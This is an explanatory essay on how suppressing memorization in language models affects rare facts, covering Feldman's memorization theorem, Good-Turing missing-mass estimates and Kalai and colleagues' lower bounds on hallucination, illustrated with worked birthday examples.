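# Suppressing memorization in language models while keeping rare facts

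## Memorized facts, hallucination and the long tail

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Some of what it learns follows rules. English nouns mostly take an s in the plural, for example, so a model trained on enough plurals can form the plural of a noun that wasn't in its training data. Other facts, such as a particular retired schoolteacher's birthday, can't be inferred from anything else, so a model can give them reliably only if it stored them during training. Researchers have proposed many ways to make models memorize less, often to stop them from copying private or copyrighted text. However, a method that discourages storage in general may also remove the schoolteacher's birthday, and the model may well give a wrong date when someone asks for it.

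Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like birthdays arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out once it has the rule for comparing numbers. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why. Most made-up sentences of that form would be false. Many facts fall between the two categories. For instance, a person's career gives some hint of their year of birth but none of the day, so birthdays are a convenient example of a purely arbitrary fact.

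### Weights, loss and memorization

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights of a model are its adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, and together they determine what probability it gives to every possible next token. Training changes the weights little by little so as to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the training text. For one text with tokens x₁ to x_T, Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, write the standard loss as

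L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

averaged over all the training texts. Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. If a model treats all 365 dates as equally likely, the right date adds log 365, or about 5.9 in natural logarithms (taking the date as a single token). The loss falls whether the model improves by finding a rule or by storing the date, and for a birthday only storage helps.

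A model memorizes when its output depends on a particular training example or repeated string, rather than on a pattern that many examples share. It generalizes when it uses such a pattern to succeed on new cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures memorization by comparing models trained with and without a given example. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguish information a model holds about the process that generates the data from information about the particular dataset it was trained on. Their example is a training text that gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later prints all 31 digits may have stored them or may have calculated them. The output alone doesn't show which, so correct reproduction is not proof of memorization.

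Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the opening of a training text and checking whether it continues with exactly the words that followed. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use openings of 64 tokens and continuations of 48.

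Factual memorization is the storage of a fact that cannot be inferred from other data, in a form that can answer differently worded questions. "Paris is the capital of France" is the example that Merullo and colleagues give of something between recitation and generalization: a specific piece of information, but one that does not depend on any particular sentence. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, test for it by asking questions about facts that the model has met only inside documents. A model might recite an obituary from its first line and still fail on the question "When was she born?", or answer the question without being able to recite a line. (Storing a fact and producing it on request are themselves separable steps.)

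A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its weights, with no supplied text and no search. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorize everything before the exam. In an open-book setting, the model receives an article or looks one up, and only needs to read it correctly.

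### The long tail

People write down some facts far more often than others. Thousands of pages mention Einstein's birthday, while a schoolteacher's may appear in only one obituary. The long tail consists of items that each appear rarely but together make up a large share of the data.

The standard mathematical model of the long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. The second item appears half as often as the top one, and the thousandth appears a thousandth as often. With 50,000 items, the top hundred account for roughly 45% of all mentions. The 49,000 items below rank 1,000 still account for about a third, though each makes up less than one mention in 11,000. Feldman finds that in a sample of 50,000 draws from this 50,000-item distribution, about 17% of the draws should be items that appear exactly once.

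The tail persists as developers collect more text. New text repeats some old items but also introduces new ones, and Kalai and Vempala point out that under power laws of this sort, a constant fraction of items often still appears only once as the dataset grows. Developers also deliberately remove duplicate documents from their training data, which further reduces how often items appear.

The long tail includes more than birthdays. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it into languages and dialects with little written text, cultures with a small presence online, specialist subjects such as rare diseases and the procedural rules of lower courts, and knowledge that is rare because of its date. The last group includes events too recent for the training data and history that few people now write about.

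The far end of the tail includes singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source never appeared in the training data.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 birthday statements, all true, each giving one person's name and a day of the year. Of these, 2,000 are singletons, meaning they concern people the corpus mentions only once, and the other 8,000 concern people it mentions at least twice. Leaving out 29 February, every birthday question has 365 possible answers, only one of them right, and no pattern connects names with dates. A model that had stored none of the singletons and guessed at random would get five or six of them right. Real corpora are messier, with errors and several ways of writing each date, but the 20% singleton share is close to the 17% in Feldman's Zipf example.

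### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any output that the model's sources do not support, such as a summary that adds a detail missing from the original. The narrower meaning fits the birthday example better because the error is about a fact in the world.

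Pretraining on raw text produces a model that continues documents. Users rarely use this model directly. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the version described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers choose between replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains with those predictions as its reward. Here, an aligned model is one post-trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) adopted these three criteria as "simple and memorable", but notes that they are ambiguous and sometimes conflict.

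Honesty in this sense covers what a model conveys about the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic wants its model to acknowledge a lack of knowledge where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). OpenAI wants its assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence (Model Spec, 2025). Models can fall short of these aims, but the aims imply that a model with no record of the schoolteacher's birthday should not invent one.

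The alternative is abstention, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The survey treats abstention as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and hedged replies, which express doubt but still offer a guess, further along. Its definition also includes refusals on grounds of harm, which raise different questions from refusals over a missing fact.

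### Two senses of calibration

Whether a model should abstain depends on how sure it is, so it matters whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at the 30% level if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use, as when a forecaster gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

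For language models the word has two meanings, and arguments about hallucination go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

Generative calibration concerns the text a model generates, and Kalai and Vempala define it over pieces of information rather than words. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a probability of about z also have, on average, a frequency of about z in the language it learned from. Suppose that one birthday statement in 10,000 concerns a woman called Maren Holt, and that a model has retained her name but not her birthday. It writes about her at the right rate and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each possible sentence has a probability of 1 in 3,650,000. In the source, the true sentence has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the 364 false ones have a frequency of zero, so the average is also 1 in 3,650,000. The model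 is therefore perfectly calibrated as a generator, even though 364 out of every 365 sentences it writes about Holt's birthday are false.

Answer calibration concerns a model that attaches a confidence to each answer it gives. The model is calibrated if its answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Asked for Holt's birthday, the same model would pick a date with a confidence of 1/365, or about 0.3%, and would be right about that often, so it is calibrated in this sense as well. A confidence of 0.3% is a good reason to abstain, and an assistant that reports it misleads nobody. A generator that samples a sentence gives a date without the confidence. It will also seldom stop to admit ignorance because, as Kalai and Vempala remark, people's documents do not usually contain such retractions.

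Calibration tests often use multiple-choice questions, where the model spreads its probability over a few letters, and a good result on them does not establish generative calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also notes a tension on rare facts in particular, since good calibration could require a generator to give some probability to statements that are absent from its training data and may be false.

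### Why people want less memorization

The oldest complaint about memorization concerns privacy. Training data can include medical records and private messages, and a model that repeats them exposes the people concerned. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) add that repeated text, which is easy to memorize, is often of low quality, and that models memorize some texts more than others. Memorization also raises copyright concerns, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the main legal risk to exact reproduction rather than to learning facts.

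Memorization also poses a scientific problem, because a high test score may reflect stored answers if the questions have leaked into the training data. Zhang and Emami describe how such a model can be brittle, handling a problem in its familiar wording but failing when someone changes it. A developer who mistakes this recall for the ability to solve problems will trust the model on problems it can't solve.

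Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, go further and object to storing any facts in the weights. A stored fact can be outdated or incomplete, and it can override a correct document the user has just supplied. They propose training models on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and organizations. A sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's birth would keep its date but lose his name, so the model could not link the two. The model should then learn language and reasoning, and take its facts from documents at the time of use. The loss of closed-book recall is intended. Roberts and colleagues had already named two drawbacks of keeping facts in weights that support this view: the model does not indicate where an answer came from, and developers cannot directly update or delete a single fact.

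### Why others want it kept

The proposal works only when a good source is available, but people often just ask language models questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say it is almost always desirable for a model to memorize facts in a way that carries over to new questions. Zhang and Emami list uses that need exact wording, such as dosage instructions, standard legal clauses and sacred texts. They also list dates, technical specifications and the rare patterns of endangered languages.

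Fairness is another argument for allowing memorization. Feldman argues that limiting it can disproportionately harm groups that appear less often in the data, because a model has few other examples from which to infer their cases. Badhe and colleagues make a similar point about regions and communities whose historical records reached the web late or unevenly. A loss that barely changes average accuracy could remove most of what a model has stored about them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers a different reason, which is that a model may combine rare things it has stored. A question might require two obscure facts that no document contains together, and a model that had discarded either one could not answer it.

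The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The copyright complaint is about wording, and most of the case for keeping memorization is about content, so a method that removed recitation but kept facts would satisfy many people in both camps. It would not satisfy everyone, because a dosage instruction may need its exact words, and privacy is often a matter of content. A paraphrase exposes a home address just as much as a verbatim copy does. Similarly, the schoolteacher's birthday is a harmless detail to a local historian but personal data to the schoolteacher. We can't use how often it appears in the training data to decide whether a model should keep it, because private facts and merely obscure ones are both rare.

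## Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorization

Feldman notes that deep learning models typically get 95–100% of their training examples right even when they score only 50–80% on new ones, and argues that this is because the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data about rare cases, not errors in the labels. With so little data, on this account, memorizing is the best available strategy. Textbooks, by contrast, usually present memorization as the opposite of generalization. They treat a model that fits every training example, including the mislabeled ones, as having learned noise, and recommend preventing this with regularization, meaning any change to training that favours simpler or more stable solutions over an exact fit to the data.

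### The memorization score

The theory concerns classification, in which a model assigns a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Take a training set S, in which example i consists of an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Feldman defines the memorization score of example i as

mem(i) = P(a model trained on S labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(a model trained on S without example i labels xᵢ as yᵢ).

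A typical photograph of a bird scores close to 0, because models can get it right by training on the other bird photographs. A score close to 1 means that models get the example right only if they trained on it. If we treat the 365 dates as labels, a birthday that appears once scores 1 − 1/365, or about 0.997, if the model has stored it.

The average score over the training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones (apart from a negligible difference of one training example). A model with 100% accuracy on training examples and 76% on new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

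The score can miss memorized facts that appear more than once in the data. If two documents give the same person's birthday, removing either one leaves the other, so both may score near zero even though the model has stored the date. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model inferred a fact from a pattern.

### The cost of not fitting rare examples

Feldman divides the data into subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs that share a label. Birds against the sky might form one subpopulation and birds half hidden in foliage another. In the simplest version of the theory, each subpopulation is a single item. The learning algorithm may have access to the overall distribution of frequencies, but not to the frequency of any particular item.

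The theorem compares any learning algorithm with the best possible one given the same amount of data. For the singletons among n training examples, it gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

The full theorem adds similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on. The coefficient τ₁ depends only on n and the distribution of frequencies:

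τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of an item and E is an average over the frequency distribution. An item with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages α over items, weighting each by this probability. τ₁ is therefore the expected frequency of an item that has appeared once, which is also the probability that the next query will concern that item.

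This makes the theorem fairly intuitive. A model that gets a singleton wrong makes an error every time that item comes up again, which happens with probability τ₁ on average. When all the labels are correct, the best algorithm stores every training label and predicts the most likely label for everything else.

In the Zipf example from the previous section, where about 17% of the 50,000 draws are singletons, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, while the rarest item has a frequency of 0.09/n. An algorithm that guesses among ten equally common labels for every singleton therefore adds about 7 percentage points of error. Even the best algorithm has an error of about 15% here, because many items never appear in the training data.

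### A worked case

Feldman also considers a distribution with only two frequencies, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose a source contains only birthday statements. It mentions 500 local politicians, each in one of every 1,000 statements, and 500,000 private individuals, each in one of every million. Each group accounts for half of the statements. A model trains on 1,000 statements from this source.

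| Group | Frequency of each person | Expected singletons | Error added if the model stores none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 politicians | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4 percentage points |
| 500,000 private individuals | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05 percentage points |

The coefficient is the average frequency of these 684 people:

τ₁ ≈ (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684 ≈ 0.00027.

Almost all of the cost comes from the politicians. An algorithm that knew who was who could ignore the 500 private individuals and lose a twentieth of a percentage point. But the training data show only that each of the 684 people appeared once. If the algorithm drops half of them at random, it loses about 9 points. (People who appear twice are easier to place, since about 92 politicians will do so and probably no private individual.)

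If 50 celebrities replace the politicians, each appearing in one of every 100 statements, they still take up half of the source, but nearly all of them appear several times. There are still about 500 singletons, almost all of them private individuals, and storing none of them adds less than a tenth of a percentage point of error. Feldman proves a general version of this result: not fitting singletons adds very little error if hardly any of the data consists of items with frequencies around 1/n. So a long tail makes memorization necessary only if it includes enough items that are just common enough to appear about once.

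### Why noise gets stored too

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the dates in a corpus are typing errors. For a person who appears once, the recorded date is still right 90% of the time, and no other date is nearly as likely. The model therefore does best to store all such dates, including the wrong ones. In Feldman's extension of the theorem, the accuracy lost by not fitting such an example is proportional to the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. Here that margin is about 0.9. But if a person appears five times and four of the dates agree, the model should ignore the fifth.

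In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing work for grouping valid but unusual examples with noise. They distinguish rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and errors, and they want developers to preserve the atypical examples while suppressing the errors. One sign they discuss is agreement between models, since separately trained models tend to agree more on valid rare examples than on outliers.

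This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the algorithm has no such extra clue. A birthday has few of the clues that a photograph may contain. Nothing about "3 May" shows that the writer meant 5 May, and models trained on the same typing error will give the same wrong date. The website's reliability could help, but only if training takes it into account.

Feldman also calculates how much error is added when an algorithm's memorization score can't exceed 0.5. With ten labels, 5,000 subpopulations under a Zipf distribution and 50,000 examples, the limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error. With 10,000 examples, it adds about 3.5. If one dataset contains a group of each size, the limit adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group, which quantifies the fairness concern in the previous section.

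### Tests on images

Measuring the score directly would require retraining a model many times without each example, which means millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only thousands. They trained each model on a random 70% of the images, and for every image compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

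About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, though a difference of 0.8 points is modest for almost a third of the data. This is consistent with the theory, under which some memorized images should be useless, and Feldman and Zhang found mislabeled pictures and outliers among them.

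Feldman and Zhang's other test is closer to the theory. If memorizing a rare example helps a model classify others from the same subpopulation, some training images should each make a large difference to accuracy on one or a few test images. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

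| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The paired test images accounted for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall, so the removed training images had improved accuracy almost only on the test images they were paired with.

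Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs. Removing an image also removes everything a model might learn from it, so the experiment measures the value of having the image, and only indirectly the value of memorizing it.

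In an earlier experiment, Arpit and colleagues found that some regularization techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without much harm to their accuracy on real ones, which seemed to be evidence that accuracy does not require memorization. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fit the real training labels nearly perfectly, while scoring at most 78% on the test set. They were therefore still memorizing real examples, even though they had become worse at memorizing noise. With the two techniques that did leave some real examples unfitted, test accuracy tended to fall along with the ability to fit random labels. Testing a suppression method on random labels may therefore be a poor way to measure its effect on rare but genuine examples.

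### Tests on language tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and sort questions by topic. They estimated each example's score from how the probability of its label would change if the example counted slightly less in training, which avoided retraining thousands of models.

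On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The most memorized reviews were also unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, about 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall.

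One highly memorized example depends on something close to a singleton fact. It pairs a sentence about a man listening to music on his iPod with one about a man listening to an mp3 player, and the first implies the second only if an iPod is an mp3 player. Zheng and Jiang found the two terms together only once in the training data. But the tasks had between two and ten possible labels, and most of the examples required judgment rather than knowledge of an isolated fact. The results support the theory for text classification but do not test closed-book recall.

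### When irrelevant details must be stored

Feldman's theorem covers only labels, but models have also stored phone numbers and addresses that seem useless for prediction. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some tasks an accurate model must store such details too.

In one task, each example is a list of d yes-or-no features. Examples in the same cluster have the same values for a small share of these features, and the rest are random. With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 features, for instance, a cluster might fix a few hundred. The model has to identify which cluster a new example comes from. If it were trained on several examples from a cluster, it could find the features that stay the same. With only one, it can't tell the fixed features from the random ones, so it has to store most of the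 example's features to recognize the next example from that cluster.

Brown and colleagues measure how much information a model stores about its training examples, from the perspective of an observer who already knows the true source of the data. This observer knows which features each cluster fixes, so the measure includes only information specific to the sample. When there are about as many examples as clusters, any algorithm close to the best possible accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to nd, a constant fraction of the entire dataset.

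Another of their tasks resembles language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. The model receives the beginning of the string, up to a random point, and must predict the next bit. If it trained on one beginning from that subpopulation, the bit to predict at test time could be at any position, so every stored bit might be the answer. In the noiseless version with a single subpopulation, an algorithm whose error is within ε of the best possible must store at least a fraction 1 − h(2ε) of the average training string, where h is the binary entropy function. For ε = 1%, that is about 86%.

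A lower bound on information doesn't show that an attacker can extract that information. Brown and colleagues therefore trained logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data from the cluster task and attacked them using only queries. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the bits in the singletons.

### How the requirement falls with more data

These bounds depend on clusters that appear only once. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to clusters with several examples. Its basic task is to decide whether a new point belongs to a particular cluster, given n examples from that cluster. Each example has d coordinates, and each coordinate gives only a little information about the cluster's centre.

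The argument has three steps:

1. To classify a new point accurately, the model must contain at least some fixed amount of information about points of that kind, and it can get this only from the training examples.
2. A new point resembles the training examples only weakly. Of the information a model stores about the examples, at most a fraction ρ also bears on the new point. (A strong data processing inequality is a result that sets such a limit.) In this task ρ is roughly n/d.
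3. The model must therefore store at least about 1/ρ, or d/n, bits about its examples. Feldman and colleagues also subtract what the model knows about the cluster itself, and the remainder is still of this order.

With d = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, a cluster with one example requires about 10,000 bits and a cluster with ten examples requires about 1,000. The requirement falls because averaging several examples cancels some of their individual peculiarities. A simple algorithm comes close to the bound by averaging the examples and keeping only about d/n coordinates, as long as n is not much larger than √d. In the yes-or-no cluster task, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example.

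For a whole dataset, the decline can still be slow. With k equally frequent clusters, about k log k examples are enough to make singletons very unlikely, and the 2020 bound then no longer applies. But each cluster still has only about log k examples, and Feldman and colleagues show that for tasks like their basic one, the total remains proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors.

A model has to store a person's birthday no matter how many documents describe that person. If an obituary, a school newsletter and a parish register all give Maren Holt's date of birth, a model can discard the differences in wording, but it still needs the date. The measure leaves out information about the source itself, such as a birthday that every document repeats.

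### From labels to facts

A language model is also a classifier, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Feldman and colleagues connect their results to language models through the way these models represent text. Similar texts lie close together in the representation space and tend to have similar continuations, and many of the resulting clusters have few training examples. This makes it plausible that the theorems apply, but the argument is an analogy, and the proofs use much simpler data than web text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent subpopulations is a significant simplification for natural language, although they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

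Feldman's argument applies to a fact only if the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer, later queries fall in the same subpopulation, and storing the training example improves the answers to those queries. Feldman calls the last condition coupling and measures its strength with λ₁, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model treats the training example and other members of its subpopulation alike. Not fitting a singleton then raises the expected error by at least λ₁τ₁, instead of at least τ₁. Feldman proves that coupling is strong for some simple algorithms, such as those that copy the label of the nearest training example when subpopulations are well separated, and expects neural networks to show it too.

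Birthdays meet the first two conditions exactly. A model can't infer Holt's birthday from a pattern, and every question about it has the same answer, however the user words it. Whether birthdays meet the third condition depends on the model, because memorizing the sentence from the obituary doesn't improve closed-book accuracy if the model can't answer a reworded question.

The theorem also assumes that queries follow the same distribution as the training data. People may ask about some obscure facts far more often than they write about them, and never ask about others, so τ₁ can understate or overstate how much losing a fact harms users. The theorem counts "I don't know" as an error, just like a wrong date, so it concerns accuracy rather than hallucination, which has separate bounds based on singletons. It also leaves out any benefit of memorizing an item outside that item's own subpopulation,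 such as when a question combines two rare facts.

The case for memorization is weaker for passages copied word for word. Storing a passage's exact wording helps only if the same passage appears again, which happens often with a psalm or a standard software licence but rarely with a magazine article. If the article is about a small town, later texts about the town will share some of its facts but not its sentences, so the theorem gives little reason to store the wording. The argument about singletons also doesn't apply to many of the passages that models recite, because they are neither rare nor noisy.

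The result about irrelevant details makes content harder to separate from wording. When Holt's obituary appears once, an algorithm can't be certain whether someone will later ask about her birthday, her maiden name or the hymn at her funeral, which is a reason to store all three. But the proofs apply only to an algorithm that cannot tell useful details from useless ones. A language model has trained on thousands of other obituaries, which contain plenty of evidence that dates and names come up again while stock phrases of condolence carry no information about the person. The need to memorize should therefore be weaker for real text than in the cluster task, though the theorems don't determine by how much.

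## How facts seen once set a floor on false statements

Bounds on the rate of false statements also start from singletons, because the number of singletons indicates how many people never appeared in the training data. Feldman's theorem about accuracy instead relies on the chance that a person seen once will come up again.

### Estimating the missing mass

The Good-Turing method estimates how often facts missing from a corpus will come up. The estimate of this frequency, called the missing mass, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

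To see why this works, remove one statement from the corpus at random and check whether the rest of the corpus contains the same fact. It doesn't if the statement was a singleton. The removed statement is a random draw from the source, as the next new statement will be, so the singleton share is close to the probability that the next statement contains a new fact. If fact i has frequency pᵢ and the corpus has n statements, then

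expected singleton share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The two differ by at most 1/n.

The birthday corpus has 2,000 singletons among 10,000 statements, so we estimate that about 20% of new statements from the same source would concern somebody the corpus never mentions. We can check this method against the earlier example with politicians and private individuals, where we know the true frequencies. That example has about 684 singletons in 1,000 statements, which gives an estimate of 68.4%. The politicians missing from the training data account for 18.4% of the source and the missing private individuals for another 49.9%, for a total of 68.3%.

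Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that holds for any distribution of frequencies. With 99% probability, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true missing mass for 10,000 statements, and within 0.6 points for a million. The guarantee requires independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Web text doesn't fully meet these conditions, because ten websites may copy the same obituary, and developers then remove some of the copies.

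### The bound for calibrated generators

Kalai and Vempala turn this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They make the generator's task easier than it is in practice by assuming that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that no user supplies a misleading prompt. Their proof depends mainly on two other assumptions. The first is that false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones. The second is that, given the training data, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true, so the missing facts can't be inferred from patterns in the data.

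Let U be the set of statements absent from the training data. A generator that is calibrated in the generative sense must give U about as much total probability as the source does, an amount called the missing mass. Calibration allows the generator to average over a group that includes both absent statements and training facts, which can shift some probability towards the training facts. This shift is negligible because the absent statements are so numerous and each is so improbable. Almost all statements in U are false, and the generator has no way to separate the true ones, so nearly all of its output from U is hallucination.

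Replacing the missing mass with its estimate gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n.

Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move between statements to make the generator calibrated. The third term is tiny for sentences about who ate what, where, when and why, because far more combinations are false than true. For birthdays, the ratio of true to false statements is as high as 1/364, so the term is 0.82 and the bound doesn't guarantee any false statements. This happens because the proof is so general, not because a generator can avoid errors on birthdays, as a later theorem by Kalai and colleagues makes clear.

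No general argument could give a much higher floor, because Kalai and Vempala construct an almost perfectly calibrated generator whose hallucination rate is at most the singleton share. It divides a probability equal to that share evenly among the statements absent from the training data, and divides the rest evenly among the training facts. This generator would be useless as a language model, but it satisfies the definitions.

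The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Unremarkable posts and meeting notes may contain many facts that appear nowhere else. Books and articles usually appear in several catalogues and reference lists, so few of them appear only once in the training data. When a model invents references, there must therefore be another cause, such as limited storage. Arithmetic has no such floor either, because a model can learn the rule.

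### Allowing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues derive a similar floor by comparing generating statements with judging whether a statement is valid. Their argument also covers prompts and abstention, which the earlier bound did not.

In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the source and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, it accepts a statement when it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. For a model without prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

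generator's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weaker measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements and the total the source gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test, in which each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the total. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the source, and therefore 5% of the test. A calibrated model must then give about 10% of its own probability to rejected statements. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

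For birthdays absent from the training data, the judge can do no better than chance. Its training didn't depend on those dates, so we could choose them at random afterward without changing the model. The judge is then wrong about half the time on statements about these people, so its overall error rate is at least about half of the missing mass. Doubling that bound gives the missing mass.

To include abstention, Kalai and colleagues suppose that the source answers each question with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that receives an answer exactly once in the N training examples. If s is the number of singletons divided by N, then with a probability of at least 99%

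error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. An abstention does not count as an error. With s = 20% and perfect calibration, the guarantee depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Subtracted for sampling error | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 percentage points | none |
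| 1,000,000 | 11.8 percentage points | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 18.0% |

The guarantee therefore gives no useful lower bound for the corpus of 10,000 birthdays, but the expected error rate is still about 20%. A calibrated generator that memorizes every date in the corpus and picks dates at random for everyone else gets, on average, 364 out of 365 of the missing birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use a generator of this kind to show that their floor is nearly the best possible.

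A model can avoid the floor by answering differently from its training source. If it always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors, but δ is large when the source usually answers. A program that looks up questions in a fixed database and otherwise abstains makes no errors either. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, except for base models, which have only been pretrained.

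The standard loss tends to make base models calibrated. If the calibration error δ were not zero, a developer could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a constant and rescaling the total to 1. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have a small δ once training reaches a minimum. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing.

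### Facts a model saw but didn't keep

These bounds concern facts that are absent from the training data. They don't cover facts that the model saw but failed to store, such as a schoolteacher's birthday that appeared in one obituary. The generator that comes close to the floor memorizes every answer in its training data, so 20% is roughly the error rate of a calibrated generator with a perfect memory, and forgetting raises that rate.

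We can only infer how much it adds, because neither paper analyses methods that suppress memorization. The argument about absent birthdays requires only that the trained model doesn't depend on those dates. If a method stopped a model from learning anything from the dates of singletons, the model wouldn't depend on those dates either. The same argument would then apply, and the model would treat facts that appeared once in training like facts that never appeared.

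In Feldman's Zipf example, about 17% of the draws are singletons, so the missing mass is also about 17%. Each singleton has an expected frequency of 0.47/n, so together they account for another 8% of later draws. If each item were a person with a birthday, a generator that kept all the dates would have no information for about 17% of its statements, and one that lost the singletons' dates would have none for about 25%.

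Generative calibration would not prevent this loss, as the example of Maren Holt showed.

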